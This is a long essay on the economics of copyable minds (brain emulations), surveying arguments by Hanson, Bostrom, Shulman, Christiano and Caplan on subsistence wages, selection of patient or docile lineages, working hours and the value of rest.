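With five lineages, most of the margin disappears. If they compete by underbidding each other instead of limiting how many copies they run, two may be enough to bring the wage down to 2 dollars. A single lineage could charge much more if employers had few alternatives. With a demand elasticity of 1.2, for example, its most profitable wage would be 12 dollars an hour.

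The surplus may also have to cover training. If each lineage spends 90,000 dollars an hour teaching its lawyers and keeping their knowledge up to date, five lineages break even and a sixth would lose money. The wage is then 11 percent above the running cost, but the copies have nothing extra to spend on themselves.

The copies might come from only a few lineages, which could limit competition. Hanson thought that if scanning a brain cost much more than copying an upload, or if even the earliest uploads ran very fast, the first uploads could have a strong advantage over later ones because they would have more experience and a proven record. He suggested that billions of copies of the first few dozen uploads might fill almost all kinds of jobs. A few dozen lineages could still compete strongly if several of them learned each trade. Incomes would probably stay above subsistence longest in trades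 that take many years to learn and have room for only one or two lineages.

A lineage also has to control its own members. When it runs 625,000 copies at 4 dollars an hour, one more copy earns a surplus of 2 dollars an hour and lowers the others' combined wages by about the same amount. A copy who secretly duplicates herself can keep the surplus, while hundreds of thousands of relatives share the loss. If many copies do this, the wage falls towards 2 dollars an hour.

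Piracy could have the same effect from outside. A thief who obtains one copy of a trained lawyer gets her skills without paying for her training. Running more copies is profitable as long as the wage exceeds the cost of hardware and of avoiding detection. If hiding a copy costs 50 cents an hour, and thieves can add as many as they like, the wage cannot stay above $2.50 an hour. The original lineage may then be unable to recover its training costs, so it has less reason to learn new skills.

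Uploads would have to fear enslavement by pirates as well as lower wages. Hanson warned that an upload who lost a single copy might end up with millions of copies "tortured into working as slaves". He expected uploads to be somewhat paranoid about security. They might prefer physical bodies, with skulls that self-destruct when someone breaks into them, to rented computers, and they might avoid travelling as data without strong encryption. These precautions would protect a lineage's margin but add to its running costs.

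A skill can lose its value even if nobody steals it. In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, Shulman and Bostrom (2020) note that an owner can delete a digital mind and immediately run the newest edition on the same hardware. If the new edition does twice as much work per hour, competition halves the price of that work. An old edition that earned 2 dollars an hour then earns 1 dollar, while its hardware still costs 2 dollars an hour. They expect this pressure to make replacement very frequent, and point out that obsolete digital minds, like humans, might be unable to survive on the new wage.

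### Copies that own property

A copy that owns property has income beyond its wage. Suppose the 2.5 million copies in the original example each earn $2 an hour, which just covers their running cost, and also own equal shares of the fixed factor. The factor brings in $5 million an hour, or another $2 per copy, so each copy's income is twice its running cost.

Their wage is still 2 dollars, because a copy's savings do not make its work more valuable to an employer. If a copy with savings demands 3 dollars, an employer can hire one without savings for 2.

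Owning a computer would help less than owning land if computer prices keep falling. In an example from Hanson's growth model, a machine worker costs 10,000 dollars and earns about 4,000 dollars a year. Roughly 3,500 dollars of that offsets the machine's falling price, and only 500 dollars is a return. A copy who owns her machine saves the rent, but if she spends everything she earns, her wealth shrinks each year.

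Copying also divides property. A copy that costs 2 dollars an hour to run needs 17,520 dollars a year. At 5 percent interest, savings of 350,400 dollars would pay for this without any work. If the copy shares those savings equally with nine new copies, each of the ten receives only 20 cents an hour in interest and has to earn the other 1.80 dollars. A copy that starts in debt for its hardware has even less, because it has to make repayments out of its wage.

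Copies could use up all the benefit of their property by supporting more copies. In the example with the fixed factor, each of the 2.5 million copies has an income of 4 dollars an hour. Suppose they want as many relatives as possible and spend their extra income on supporting more copies, who also receive equal shares. The population can then grow to 10 million, with each copy getting 1 dollar an hour in wages and 1 dollar from the fixed factor. This total of 2 dollars just covers a copy's running cost, and wages make up half of it. Something similar could happen to peasants who own their land but keep dividing it among more children.

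Whether copies' incomes stay above subsistence therefore depends heavily on who pays for new copies. *Superintelligence 17* summarises Bostrom's view that if new minds draw on a common pool of resources, selection for those that tend to reproduce will probably increase the population until resources run out. This can be avoided if parents provide for their copies from their own wealth. A lineage that makes few copies can then stay rich even if others become poor. Hanson predicted that uploads who avoided heavy copying would leave descendants who were rich but made up a shrinking share of both population and total wealth.

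Property could become more important than wages for people too. Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* argues that labour's share of income will probably approach zero, making inheritance more important. Even if the share settled at a few percent, or the earnings of a few top entertainers kept it higher, most people would depend on other income. Economic Forces' *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* (2026) discusses an essay in which Trammell and the writer Dwarkesh Patel also predict that labour's share will go to zero.

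A copy that a company owns can't build up its own savings, however much its work is worth. An emulation of a wealthy person might start with considerable property if the law let her keep it.

### When the wage result holds

A copy's wage falls to its running cost if anyone can add another equally good worker and neither the existing workers nor their owners can limit the numbers. It stays higher if training is expensive or a few lineages can keep rivals and thieves out of a trade. Growth and new inventions do not prevent the fall as long as the number of copies can catch up. A shortage of hardware can keep the wage up for a while, but the copies benefit only if they own the hardware.

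Whether this wage is too low for a human depends on how cheap hardware becomes compared with food and housing, and on how different people remain from the copies competing with them. Technical progress could keep human wages high for a long time, even while every copy earns only its running cost.

A copy's income will fall to subsistence along with its wage only if the copy has no income from property, or spends that income on making more copies. This condition is less certain to hold than the one on wages, because it depends on the law and on what the copies want. In a standardised trade such as contract law, which many lineages could learn, probably nothing would keep wages above subsistence, but some of the lawyers could remain rich if they owned land or shares and stopped copying themselves.

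## Which copies does selection favour?

The lawyers who own shares and stop copying themselves may stay rich, but they will make up a shrinking part of the population. The traits of the rest depend on selection, the change in a population's make-up when some heritable traits lead to more copies than others.

Selection happens in any population where members differ, offspring resemble their parents, and some of the differences affect how many offspring each member leaves. Copyable minds would easily meet the last condition, because copies cost money and some lineages will earn or save more than others.

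Copies would also inherit traits more reliably than any animal does, because a copy gets the whole mind, while a child gets only half of each parent's genes. If a lawyer becomes thrifty at forty, copies made of her after that are thrifty from the start. Hanson thought that ideas picked up from other people would therefore interfere less with selection than they do among humans.

Variation is harder to find. A million exact copies of one lawyer have no differences that they could pass on, so if half of them went bankrupt, the remaining lawyers would be no different on average in any trait they could pass on.

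### Where new differences would come from

Errors in copying DNA supply new variants in living things, but software is copied with far fewer errors. Shulman pointed out on his blog, Reflective Disequilibrium (2012), that computers can compare redundant copies of a file and repair it with error-correcting codes, which makes a meaningful mutation many orders of magnitude less likely than in life on Earth.

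At first, most of the variation would come from scanning different people. Selection could go quite far by multiplying copies of the most extreme person scanned, but copying could not produce anyone more extreme. Suppose willingness to work for low pay varies as height does among men, with an average of 175 centimetres and a standard deviation (the usual measure of spread) of 7. The tallest of 1,000 men would typically be about 198 centimetres tall, and the tallest of a million about 209.

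Hanson expected that the most common values among uploads would soon be those of the few originals with the most extreme values. After that, selection could shift values no faster than individual people's values change with age or under extreme circumstances.

Learning would produce some of this change, since two copies start to diverge as soon as they have different experiences. Hanson suggested that copies might also diverge on purpose. He claimed that identical twins who live together differ more than those who grow up apart, and thought an upload with a million copies might try even harder to be different.

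Deliberate editing could be much faster. An experimenter could save a mind, try a different change on each of 1,000 copies, keep the best result and start again from there. If each round raised output by 1 percent, 70 rounds would double it. Hanson imagined crude versions that used the equivalent of drugs or even torture. He did not advocate them but thought someone would use them if they worked, and he hoped that ordinary human values were varied and flexible enough to make them unnecessary. Editing is a normal part of engineering an artificial system, so new variants would be easier to produce.

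### Why the best investor wins

Uploads would have to buy their hardware, so Hanson expected selection to favour the lineage with the highest long-run return on its investments. He counted copies, skills and even leisure as investments, since a rested worker may earn more.

Copying as much as possible is therefore a losing strategy. Suppose the running cost is 2 dollars an hour, and a lineage that values having more copies of itself keeps adding them until the newest can find only work that pays 1.80. Each of these new copies loses 20 cents an hour, or 1,752 dollars a year. A thousand of them would use up savings of 1 million dollars in about seven months. The lineage grows quickly at first, but then it has to shut copies down and has no money left to replace them.

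Hanson thinks uploads who shun copying also lose, because they pass up profitable investments. This is clearly true while a copy earns more than it costs. But once copies are so common that another one brings no better return than land or shares, a lineage that never copies itself could keep its share of the world's wealth by saving as much as its rivals do.

A lineage must also avoid ruin. Suppose it can put all its money each year into a venture that either triples it or leaves a fifth of it, with equal odds. The average gain is 60 percent a year. But one good year and one bad year leave 60 percent of the original sum, so after ten years the typical lineage has about 8 percent of what it started with. A rival that earns a safe 20 percent a year has more than six times its original wealth by then.

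In *Evolved Preferences* (1997), Hanson found this pattern in a 1992 paper by the economists Lawrence Blume and David Easley. They showed that asexual reproduction selects for investors who value every doubling of wealth equally, which makes them cautious with large stakes. It also selects for the most patient investors and those with the most accurate beliefs.

The same lineage can take large risks with individual copies. If it divides its money among 1,000 copies, each with an unrelated venture, it earns close to the average of 60 percent a year, although about half the copies do badly. Hanson therefore expected selection to favour uploads who could accept that a particular copy would probably fail and lose its hardware.

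Lenders would speed up this selection. A lineage that doubles every year using only its own earnings needs 20 years to grow from one copy to a million, but a lender who recognises a promising candidate can pay for a million copies as soon as the machines are available. Hanson thought investors would look for capable people with the most extreme and pliable values, because such people would be the most likely to repay. Selection could then depend on lenders' forecasts, long before the less suitable lineages went bankrupt.

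### The economics of inherited preferences

Hanson's essay relied on *Malthusian Selection of Preferences* (Hansson and Stuart, 1990), a paper on which preferences would survive natural selection in a population that grows until resources limit it.

In the farming model, families who spent a quarter of their income on children had a resting income of 20 units, and families who spent an eighth had one of 40. Suppose both kinds live in the same valley and children grow up to spend the same share as their parents. The families who spend a quarter multiply until income falls to 20. At that income, the others raise only half as many children as they need to replace themselves, so their numbers halve every generation. After ten generations, about one in a thousand is left. The resting income of 40 therefore lasts only while every family spends an eighth.

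This process has a limit, because parents who spend too much on children can't feed themselves or maintain their tools. Hansson and Stuart found that, in equilibrium, everyone has the preferences that produce the most descendants with the resources available, and the population is as large as the environment can sustain. People also save as if they cared about every future generation as much as their own. Economists call this level of saving the golden rule, since it gives the highest sustainable consumption per person.

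Selection favours different preferences in different environments. The model in Collins's *Natural selection and saving* implies that harsh conditions select for a stronger desire to work and save, which leads to a sparse population with a lot of equipment per person.

The anthropologist Alan Rogers, in *Evolution of Time Preference by Natural Selection*, published in 1994, worked out how patient selection should have made human beings. Consider a mother who can give up something now so that her daughter benefits when she reaches the same age. The daughter carries only half of her mother's genes. A gene that makes the mother do this therefore spreads only if the daughter gains more than twice what the mother loses. If selection has settled at the point where such a gene neither spreads nor disappears, people should want their investment to double in one generation, which requires an interest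 rate of

i = (ln 2) ÷ T + p

where T is the length of a generation in years and p is the growth rate of the population. With T at 28.9 years and no population growth, i is 2.4 percent a year.

This is close to actual long-term interest rates, although many theories could produce a similar number. Rogers also predicted that young adults would be less patient than older people. By his estimates, a 20-year-old woman should value a benefit she will receive at 40 at about 53 percent of its full value.

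An exact copy carries all of its original's heritable traits, so the gain no longer has to be twice the loss. Rogers did not discuss copies, but applying the formula to them replaces ln 2 with ln 1, which is zero, so only p remains. Population growth would then be a lineage's only reason to favour the present copy over a later one.

That exception could be large. If the population doubles every month, p is about 69 percent a month, and a lineage needs two copies next month to make up for losing one today. Even patient copies would therefore turn down slow investments in a fast-growing economy. Their patience means they would give up any amount of present comfort for a return that beat the growth rate.

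Hanson expected people's descendants to become "very patient risk-averse asexual Bayesians" (Bayesians revise their beliefs by the rules of probability). He contrasted them with the impatient, risk-taking young men of science fiction.

### How fast patience would spread

Suppose two lineages start with equal wealth and both earn 100 percent a year on it. One reinvests 90 percent of its earnings and the other 80 percent, and each spends the rest on things that do not raise its income. If they reinvest continuously, their wealth grows at 90 and 80 percent a year, and the ratio between them after t years is

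e^(0.9t) ÷ e^(0.8t) = e^(0.1t)

The thriftier lineage has 73 percent of their combined wealth after ten years and 88 percent after twenty. It has 99 percent when e^(0.1t) equals 99, which gives

t = ln 99 ÷ 0.1 ≈ 46 years

More generally, the time is 4.6 divided by the product of the rate of return and the difference between the fractions the two lineages reinvest. If both lineages spend wealth on copies in the same way, their shares of the population change as fast as their shares of wealth.

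| Return on wealth | Time from equal shares to 99 to 1 | Time for a lineage that starts with a millionth |
|---|---|---|
| 5% a year | 919 years | 3,680 years |
| 45% a year | 102 years | 409 years |
| 100% a year | 46 years | 184 years |
| 100% a month | 46 months | 184 months |

The last column shows that starting small matters surprisingly little. A lineage that starts with a millionth of the wealth needs only four times as long as one that starts with half.

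The exact times depend on how often the lineages reinvest. If they reinvest only once a year, their wealth grows by factors of 1.9 and 1.8 each year, and the change takes 85 years instead of 46.

A more serious problem is that nothing can grow this fast for long. In 46 years of such returns, the thriftier lineage would multiply its wealth by about 10^18. Land, energy or materials would run short well before then, which would lower returns and so slow selection.

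Selection would continue even without growth as long as hardware wears out. Suppose the number of machines is fixed and they wear out at a rate of 50 percent a year. The two lineages then compete to replace them, and the return settles at 56 to 59 percent a year, just enough to pay for the replacements. The change from equal shares to 99 to 1 takes about 81 years. Land does not wear out, so a lineage that lives on the rent from its land and sells none of it can keep it however much its neighbours save.

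### The same behaviour for different reasons

The calculation depends only on the share of earnings each lineage reinvests, not on why it reinvests. If one lineage reinvests 90 percent because it wants as many copies of itself as possible, and another does the same because it hopes one day to pay for a billion happy lives, their wealth grows equally fast and selection favours neither.

An agent's final values are the things it wants for their own sake, as distinct from what it must do to survive competition. In *Why might the future be good?*, the AI researcher Paul Christiano (2013) concluded that altruistic values would probably have more influence in the future than they do now. Anyone who cares what happens in a thousand years has a reason to survive and gather resources until then, whatever they plan to do with them. So competition should reward patience rather than selfishness. The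 values most likely to disappear are those that require immediate spending, such as wanting a comfortable life for oneself.

Christiano's argument explains why competition has seemed to reward selfishness in the past. Animals act on drives rather than working out what would best serve a distant goal, so an animal usually has many young only if its drives lead directly to that. People can plan further ahead, but they can't give their children exact copies of their values. A mind that could plan ahead and copy its values exactly could expand to serve a distant goal, even if it didn't enjoy expanding.

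But patient people are not necessarily kind. A sect that wants to fill the galaxy with its own monuments has as much reason to save as someone who wants to fill it with happy people. If both are equally patient, the outcome depends on how much wealth each started with and how well each invests it. Christiano's optimism therefore also requires that most people who care about the distant future want roughly decent things.

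Selection might also fail to preserve good values, even if it does not work against them. *When Does Competition Lead to Recognizable Values* (Beren, 2026) discusses how human values might survive among many competing AI systems. A reader replied on LessWrong that a sufficiently capable AI could work out when to cooperate or explore without valuing friendship or curiosity. If that is right, a population could behave in friendly ways although none of its members cared about friendship. Competition would then not remove such a value from a mind that had it, but would not restore it if editing or experience removed it.

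### When would the time to spend come?

Patient savers must eventually stop saving to get what they want, but anyone who starts to spend while rivals can still grow soon loses the means to continue. Suppose the thriftier lineage in the example reaches 99 percent of the wealth and then cuts its reinvestment from 90 percent to 40, while its rival stays at 80. If returns are still 100 percent a year, the two lineages are back to equal shares in eleven and a half years.

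Shulman's blog post describes a race with an end, in which two civilisations spread through an empty universe from neighbouring starting points. The Eudaimonians want to fill star systems with people who lead rich, happy lives, while the Locusts only want to spread as fast as possible. The Eudaimonians can send out the same kind of self-replicating probes as the Locusts, adding instructions to start creating happy lives once there is nothing left to claim.

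Those instructions would barely slow a probe. It already needs a huge store of information to navigate and build more probes, and the instructions might add only a billionth to it. Fuel, engines and factories weigh far more than the storage, so Shulman suggested the probe might lose only a trillionth of its speed. By the time the Locusts had travelled 10 billion light years, the Eudaimonians would be a hundredth of a light year behind. Accidents on the way, such as meteorite impacts, would matter much more.

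In an infinite universe, even this handicap would eventually decide the race. But the universe is expanding, so only galaxies within a few billion light years can be reached. Once someone has claimed them all, extra speed no longer helps, and the Eudaimonians can spend their resources.

The size of the handicap matters because small differences in growth compound. Suppose a lineage that works for a distant goal must spend a little effort checking its plans, while a rival simply loves work and so grows 1 percentage point a year faster. Starting from equal shares, the rival would take about 460 years to reach 99 percent. If everything happened twelve times as fast, it would take 38 years. The first lineage would keep a large share only if the competition ended well before then.

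A commenter on Shulman's post, apparently Hanson, agreed with the strategy but said it needed a lot of foresight and self-control. Shulman replied that programming self-control into a probe is easier than finding a person with that much patience. This is a fair answer for an artificial mind whose goals engineers can write down. But an emulation starts with human self-control, and error-correcting codes protect its file without stopping it from changing its mind after centuries of work. A lineage could store its original and restart from it, but the restarted copy would lack whatever the others had learned.

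Another commenter asked whether the Eudaimonians could safely stop competing. If attackers can seize a star system, its owners must keep spending on weapons, and the time for happy lives never comes. In July 2025, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith discussed in *Video and transcript of talk on can goodness compete* whether good values have inherent disadvantages in competition. One reader guessed that defence had an 80 percent chance of being easier than attack in space, and that leaving the Locusts alone would lose about 20 percent of the future's value on average, though nobody has built the weapons involved.

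An economy on Earth has no cosmic horizon, but the same condition applies. Owners can begin to spend once they have little left to gain by growing and nobody can take what they have. While they can still gain by growing, the argument from patience covers only values that can be satisfied later. It doesn't help a copy who wants a pleasant life now and will stop running before owners begin to spend.

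### Caplan's objection

Bryan Caplan doubts that Hanson has correctly identified which minds would win. He accepts the wage argument, and wrote on Econlib that the Malthusian model "finally comes into its own" once people can copy minds like software, but he objects to what Hanson says about the copies' lives and characters.

Hanson's *The Age of Em* often argues that emulations will behave as people usually do in the same situation, because they are copies of people. But Hanson also says that nearly all emulations will be copies of a tiny, carefully chosen group. Caplan (2016) asks why these would not be the most robot-like people, humble workaholics who have little personal life and serve an employer without complaint. In that case, facts about ordinary people would be a poor guide to emulations. Hanson's *Caplan Audits Age of Em* reports that Caplan thought at least 90 percent of the book's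 details would then be wrong.

In a second post, Caplan (2016) explained how he thought this would happen. Most people would not regard emulations as human, so the law would not protect them. Humans would choose whichever brains to copy and living conditions for the copies were most profitable. Employers today find it hard to tell how much a worker could do if she tried. With emulations, they could run a few dozen copies under threat of death, see what they achieved, and punish any later copy that did less. They would also breed copies for docility, as farmers do with animals, so the copies would be unlikely to rebel.

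Caplan argues in *Robin's Turing Test* that docile slaves are more profitable because their owners don't have to spend resources on frightening them into obedience. Suppose a spirited lawyer does work worth $2.40 an hour and costs 50 cents an hour to supervise, while a docile one does work worth $2.20 and costs 10 cents. If both need the same hardware, the owner makes 20 cents an hour more from the docile one.

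In *Caplan on Age of Em*, Hanson replied that emulations might be somewhat more submissive and hard-working than people today, but would still be similar enough for analogies to be useful. Workers in rich countries already accept more ranking and open dominance at work than most foragers or farmers would have. He also thought that threats of pain help only with routine physical work. An employer choosing whom to copy would want people like the few hundred most productive in the world, and fear does not motivate them.

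Close control might also be impractical. Peter McCluskey, a reader of Caplan's second post, pointed out that a human owner who checks on fast emulations once a day would leave them alone for three or four years of subjective time, about as long as the longest sea voyages of past centuries. The emulations' top managers might run fast enough to work for subjective millennia between checks. He expected that companies that gave such managers more freedom would do better than those that waited for a human's approval.

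Caplan's argument is strongest for standardised work, where an owner can easily compare copies and the work requires little initiative. If a job needs more independence and the docile lawyer's output drops to 1.90 dollars an hour, the spirited one becomes the better choice by 10 cents. Hanson's comparison with the world's most productive people seems to err in the other direction, since most jobs do not need such people, and an owner choosing from a million candidates might well find a few who are both brilliant and obedient. Caplan's account fits artificial systems even better, because their makers can train them directly for obedience.

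Hanson and Caplan also describe selection by different people. A free upload who keeps her earnings can invest them as she likes, and her lineage grows if she invests well. An owned copy multiplies if it makes money for its owner, whatever it would have done with that money. Its patience gains it nothing, because it has no savings to spend later. If most copies have owners, the argument from patient values applies to the owners, and what the copies want affects the future only by making them more or less profitable to run.

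## Would the winning copies give up leisure and comfort?

An hour of dancing uses as much hardware as an hour of legal drafting but earns nothing, whether the copy is free or owned. A rival who skips the dancing has more money left for further copies, unless the dancing improves the drafting.

### All work and no fun

Bostrom called one possible outcome "All-Work-And-No-Fun". People joke, play games, make art, dance, talk with friends and raise children largely for the sake of doing so, and much of the meaning of their lives arguably depends on it. Humans have these tendencies because they helped our ancestors survive and reproduce, but they might not help uploads do the same. The behaviour that spreads best might instead be "non-stop high-intensity drudgery", such as repetitive work to improve the eighth decimal place of some measure of output. The workers might still be conscious, but their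 world would have lost most of what makes life valuable.

Bostrom raised this possibility to weaken the belief that evolution reliably leads somewhere good. He saw no strong reason to think that competition would or would not favour drudgery.

Fun might survive as display. A peacock's tail shows that the bird is healthy, because a sick bird could not maintain one, and people may learn something similar about each other from humour or music. Bostrom doubted that display would preserve much fun. Uploads do not need to attract a mate to reproduce, and an auditor might inspect a mind directly instead of relying on such signals. Any display that survived could also be mere waste, like the ceremonies at which Kwakiutl chiefs in the American Northwest destroyed their own wealth to outdo each other. Hanson also expects emulations to show off less than people do, because they would be poorer and would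 know each other better.

Minds that keep their hobbies might also keep their property and go on living as they like. Bostrom calls them eudaemonic agents, meaning conscious agents that spend resources on activities worthwhile in themselves. He would still consider it a disaster if they became a shrinking part of the population, because their competitors would use up resources that could have supported more such lives.

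Hanson made a narrower claim in his 1994 essay. He expected selection to remove "frills", meaning consumption that does not add enough to long-term productivity. He counted leisure as a possible investment, so a holiday would survive if it added enough to later productivity to make up for the time off. Bostrom's scenario is the extreme case of Hanson's rule, in which almost no leisure meets that test.

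### How much rest can pay for itself

Suppose a copy costs 2 dollars an hour to run, or 48 dollars a day, whether or not it is working. If it works 22 hours a day, it must earn 2.18 dollars per working hour to break even, which is 1.09 times its hourly running cost. If it works 16 hours a day, it must earn 3 dollars per working hour, or 1.5 times its hourly running cost.

If both copies are equally productive per hour, competition can push the hourly wage down to 2.18 dollars. The 16-hour copy then earns 34.91 dollars a day and falls 13.09 dollars short. But an employer cares about what a copy produces, and Hanson noted that the wages in his argument were per unit of product, not per hour. The 16-hour copy can therefore survive if rest makes it at least 37.5 percent more productive per hour than its rival.

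| Hours worked out of 24 | Break-even wage per hour | Multiple of running cost | Extra hourly output needed to match the 22-hour copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 | $2.18 | 1.09 | none |
| 20 | $2.40 | 1.20 | 10% |
| 16 | $3.00 | 1.50 | 37.5% |
| 12 | $4.00 | 2.00 | 83% |
| 8 | $6.00 | 3.00 | 175% |

A lineage could try many schedules and keep the one that produces most per day. Suppose a copy that works h hours a day produces 30 − h units of work per hour, so that longer days make every hour less productive. Its daily output is

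h × (30 − h)

The 22-hour copy produces 8 units an hour and 176 a day. The 16-hour copy produces 14 units an hour and 224 a day, so it wins. The most productive schedule is 15 hours, which yields 225 units. Competition would then leave each copy nine hours off a day, but those hours might not be enjoyable. If sleep is the only thing that restores the copy, it will spend all nine hours asleep.

Taking a little more free time than the winner costs little in this example. A copy that works 12 hours produces 216 units, only 4 percent less than the best schedule. If pay per unit just covers the costs of the 15-hour copy, the 12-hour copy loses 1.92 dollars a day. Interest at 5 percent on savings of about 14,000 dollars would cover that loss indefinitely. A copy with no savings would still go bankrupt eventually, and one with savings would grow more slowly than its rivals.

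### Working hours in *The Age of Em*

Hanson's later forecast is less extreme than Bostrom's scenario. In his chapter summaries for *The Age of Em*, most emulations are workaholics who work perhaps 12 hours per subjective day (a day as they experience it, whatever their speed). An emulation on that schedule breaks even if its hourly wage is twice its hourly running cost. That wage is within the range Hanson forecasts, since he expects almost all wages to fall to within roughly a factor of four of the cost of hardware and utilities once a thousand scanned people compete for jobs and a thousand useful adjustments to their minds are available.

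In the book, the cost of running an emulation is roughly proportional to its speed, so an hour of experience costs about the same at any speed. Hanson expects emulations usually to run faster during leisure than at work. An emulation that relaxes at eight times its working speed can enjoy eight hours off while its colleagues experience one. It returns to work sooner, but its leisure is no cheaper.

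Emulations would spend their free time in virtual places of great comfort and beauty, and most would also work in virtual offices. Intelligent companions would cost more than scenery because each needs its own hardware, and Hanson thinks filling a virtual world with them would usually be far too expensive. In large standardised trades, he expects employers to create whole teams together, whose members would mostly socialise with each other.

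In *Superintelligence 18*, another session of the online seminar on Bostrom's book, one commenter thought that emulations who cared about luxury would lose out to others who ignored it and focused entirely on work. Hanson agreed that their surroundings must not be too distracting but said they could still be luxurious. A beautiful office that nobody stops to look at would put workers at little disadvantage, so there would be little selection against it, but the workers would also benefit less from it.

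Hanson expects minds to become less flexible with experience, so an emulation would eventually have to retire. In an interview with the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy, he put a useful career at perhaps a subjective century, after which the emulation would move to a slower speed. At 1,000 times human speed, which he considers typical for working emulations, a century passes in about five weeks of calendar time. A retiree at human speed would cost a thousandth as much to run, so the hardware for two years of retirement would cost only about 2 percent as much as the hardware for the career.

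A retiree at human speed experiences only one year per calendar year, and Hanson says the era of emulations may last just a year or two, so the retiree might get no more than that. How long retirees live would depend on how stable the emulations' civilisation is and on what comes after it.

The desire for leisure might also weaken. In his summaries of the later chapters, Hanson expects an industrious culture that values leisure, travel and variety less than rich people do today. He thinks emulations are unlikely to lose any major human capacity completely, but may be less inclined towards art, sex or parenting. His forecast is therefore closer to Bostrom's than it seems from the beautiful scenery in it, because a capacity adds little to life if hardly anyone uses it.

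Working twelve hours a day comes to 84 hours a week. On Overcoming Bias, Hanson wrote that he had found little academic research on people who work around 80 hours a week or more, and asked readers what such people give up. He also looked at American Time Use Survey data on how Americans aged 15 and over spent their weekdays and weekends in 2010.

| Activity | Hours per weekday | Hours per weekend day |
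|---|---|---|
| Work and related activities | 4.40 | 1.33 |
| Sleep | 8.38 | 9.34 |
| Eating and drinking | 1.20 | 1.36 |
| Leisure and sports, in total | 4.67 | 6.40 |
| Socialising and communicating | 0.55 | 1.07 |
| Religious and spiritual activities | 0.09 | 0.31 |

On weekdays, people slept about 10 percent less than at weekends but spent only half as much time socialising. If emulations responded the same way, they would keep most of their sleep and meals and see less of their friends. But these averages include people without jobs, and a short working week may be a poor guide to an 84-hour one. The survey also measures time, not output, so it cannot show whether a 12-hour working day is the most productive.

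### What tired people produce

A copy of an ordinary human that worked 22 hours a day would have at most two hours for sleep, and research on fatigue gives good reason to doubt that it could compete. The University of Pittsburgh's *After a 32-hour shift in Pittsburgh, I realized EMTs should be napping* cites a study in which people who slept four to six hours a night became much worse at sustained attention over 14 days. A lawyer who slept even less would probably miss a lot in a contract.

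The effect of long shifts is less clear. NAEMSP's *(The Lack of) EMS Sleep and Wellness* (2019) reports that, compared with rested colleagues, tired ambulance workers had 1.9 times the odds of injury and 3.6 times the odds of behaviour that compromised safety. But 24-hour shifts were not associated with worse safety than shifts of under 12 hours. This may be because crews can sometimes sleep during a long shift. If so, safety depends on how tired workers are, and hours on duty are a poor measure of that.

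Shorter breaks may also make up for the time they take. Darden Ideas to Action's *Time to Get Some Rest* describes a model by the researchers Baucells and Zhao in which fatigue grows with effort, falls with rest, makes work more unpleasant and lowers productivity. In the University of Virginia's example, a teacher grades 15 exams in ten hours without a break. The best plan in the model has four stretches of work, totalling seven and a half hours, and three 45-minute breaks.

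This plan takes 9.75 hours, including breaks. A copy that pays for every hour it runs would therefore do better with the breaks if it graded at least 14.6 exams in that time. The example depends on Baucells and Zhao's assumptions about fatigue, so it shows how breaks could earn back their cost but doesn't establish that they usually do.

In a Lithuanian Sports University experiment reported by Personnel Today, healthy men worked through a simulated office day. Those who took a ten-minute break after every 50 minutes were more likely to become mentally exhausted. The researchers suggested that stopping and restarting a task can overstimulate the brain. Fewer, longer breaks might work better, but the result suggests that some kinds of rest may not make workers more productive.

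The extra hours in a long work week are not necessarily productive. In an anecdote on Overcoming Bias, apparently Hanson's own, a young man at the aerospace company Lockheed cut his week from 40 hours to 30. His career stopped advancing altogether, rather than slowing in proportion, because his colleagues no longer thought he was serious about the job. If people work late partly to prove their commitment, copies might work shorter hours, since an employer could run a few of them on different schedules and see which schedule produced the most.

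This research supports Hanson's claim that some rest is an investment. It gives much less support to the idea that 12 hours is the best working day, because it does not compare the output of people who work 12, 15 and 18 hours a day for years. People selected for stamina might also do best on longer hours than the average person.

### Starting again from a rested state

A tired human has to take time off to recover, but the owner of a digital lawyer could save a copy of it in the morning, run it for eight hours, stop it, and start again from the saved copy. Every hour of hardware time would then be an hour of fresh work, so the break-even wage is the running cost of 2 dollars an hour. A copy that runs all day but works only 12 hours costs twice as much per working hour. This fits Hanson's estimate that using copies that end or retire after a short job cuts costs by a factor of two or three.

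The owner could even save the lawyer just after she returns from holiday. Running her for two weeks off would cost 672 dollars, or less than 7 cents per shift if the owner restarts her 10,000 times. Every copy would remember a recent holiday, but in total there would be only 336 hours of holiday for 80,000 hours of work.

A restarted lawyer forgets whatever she learned during the shift. Hanson told a reader of Caplan's review that in many jobs workers learn useful things about customers, tools and suppliers. In those jobs some copies need to keep their memories, and they will also need to sleep. In jobs where nothing is worth remembering from one day to the next, owners have hardly any reason to give tired copies time off, as long as they can find copies who accept such short lives. An artificial mind that never tires would not need rest in either kind of job.

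### Poor, busy or unhappy

A copy could have a low income, little free time or a life of suffering without the other two, though descriptions of this future often combine them. A retired copy who runs slowly may have a tiny income and all her time free. A copy who owns valuable land may be rich and still work 15 hours a day because she wants to buy more. A poor and busy copy may love her job, and a pirate could steal and torture a copy who had been neither poor nor busy.

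The wage argument implies that any copy without property would have a low income. A low income would leave it little free time only if time off didn't improve its work enough to make up for the lost hours. Whether the copy suffers depends on what its hours feel like, which we can't infer from its wage or schedule.

Hanson stressed in the seminar that most humans in history were poor, but that the life of a typical poor person was not like that of a slave. A busy emulation could still be free of hunger and sickness. In a passage of *The Age of Em* that Caplan quotes, Hanson adds that poor emulations would suffer less from low status, because most other emulations would be poor too.

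Hanson also notes that almost all animals, and almost all humans until a few hundred years ago, lived near subsistence. Caplan replies that this would not comfort a middle-class parent whose child faced such a future, and he is right that a common condition can still be bad.

One reader in the seminar objected that luxurious surroundings can give only limited pleasure. Another answered that people need something to be enthusiastic about more than they need comfort. If so, the quality of a busy copy's life depends mostly on how it feels about its work.

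### Would the most productive mood be a happy one?

Bostrom addresses this question in *Would Maximally Efficient Work Be Fun?*, a passage from *Superintelligence* (2014) that the website Qualia Computing reprinted in 2017. He warns against imagining how we would feel if we had to work constantly and never saw our families again. Surveys of living people are a little more relevant. On average, respondents rate their happiness at 3.1 on a scale from 1 to 4, and the balance of their good and bad moods averages about 0.52 on a scale from −1 to 1.

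Such figures are still weak evidence about emulations, because it would be easy to adjust an emulation's mood with the digital equivalent of drugs or brain surgery. In an unregulated economy, Bostrom expects the owners of capital to choose whichever mood brings the highest return, so an emulation's mood would depend on what makes workers most productive.

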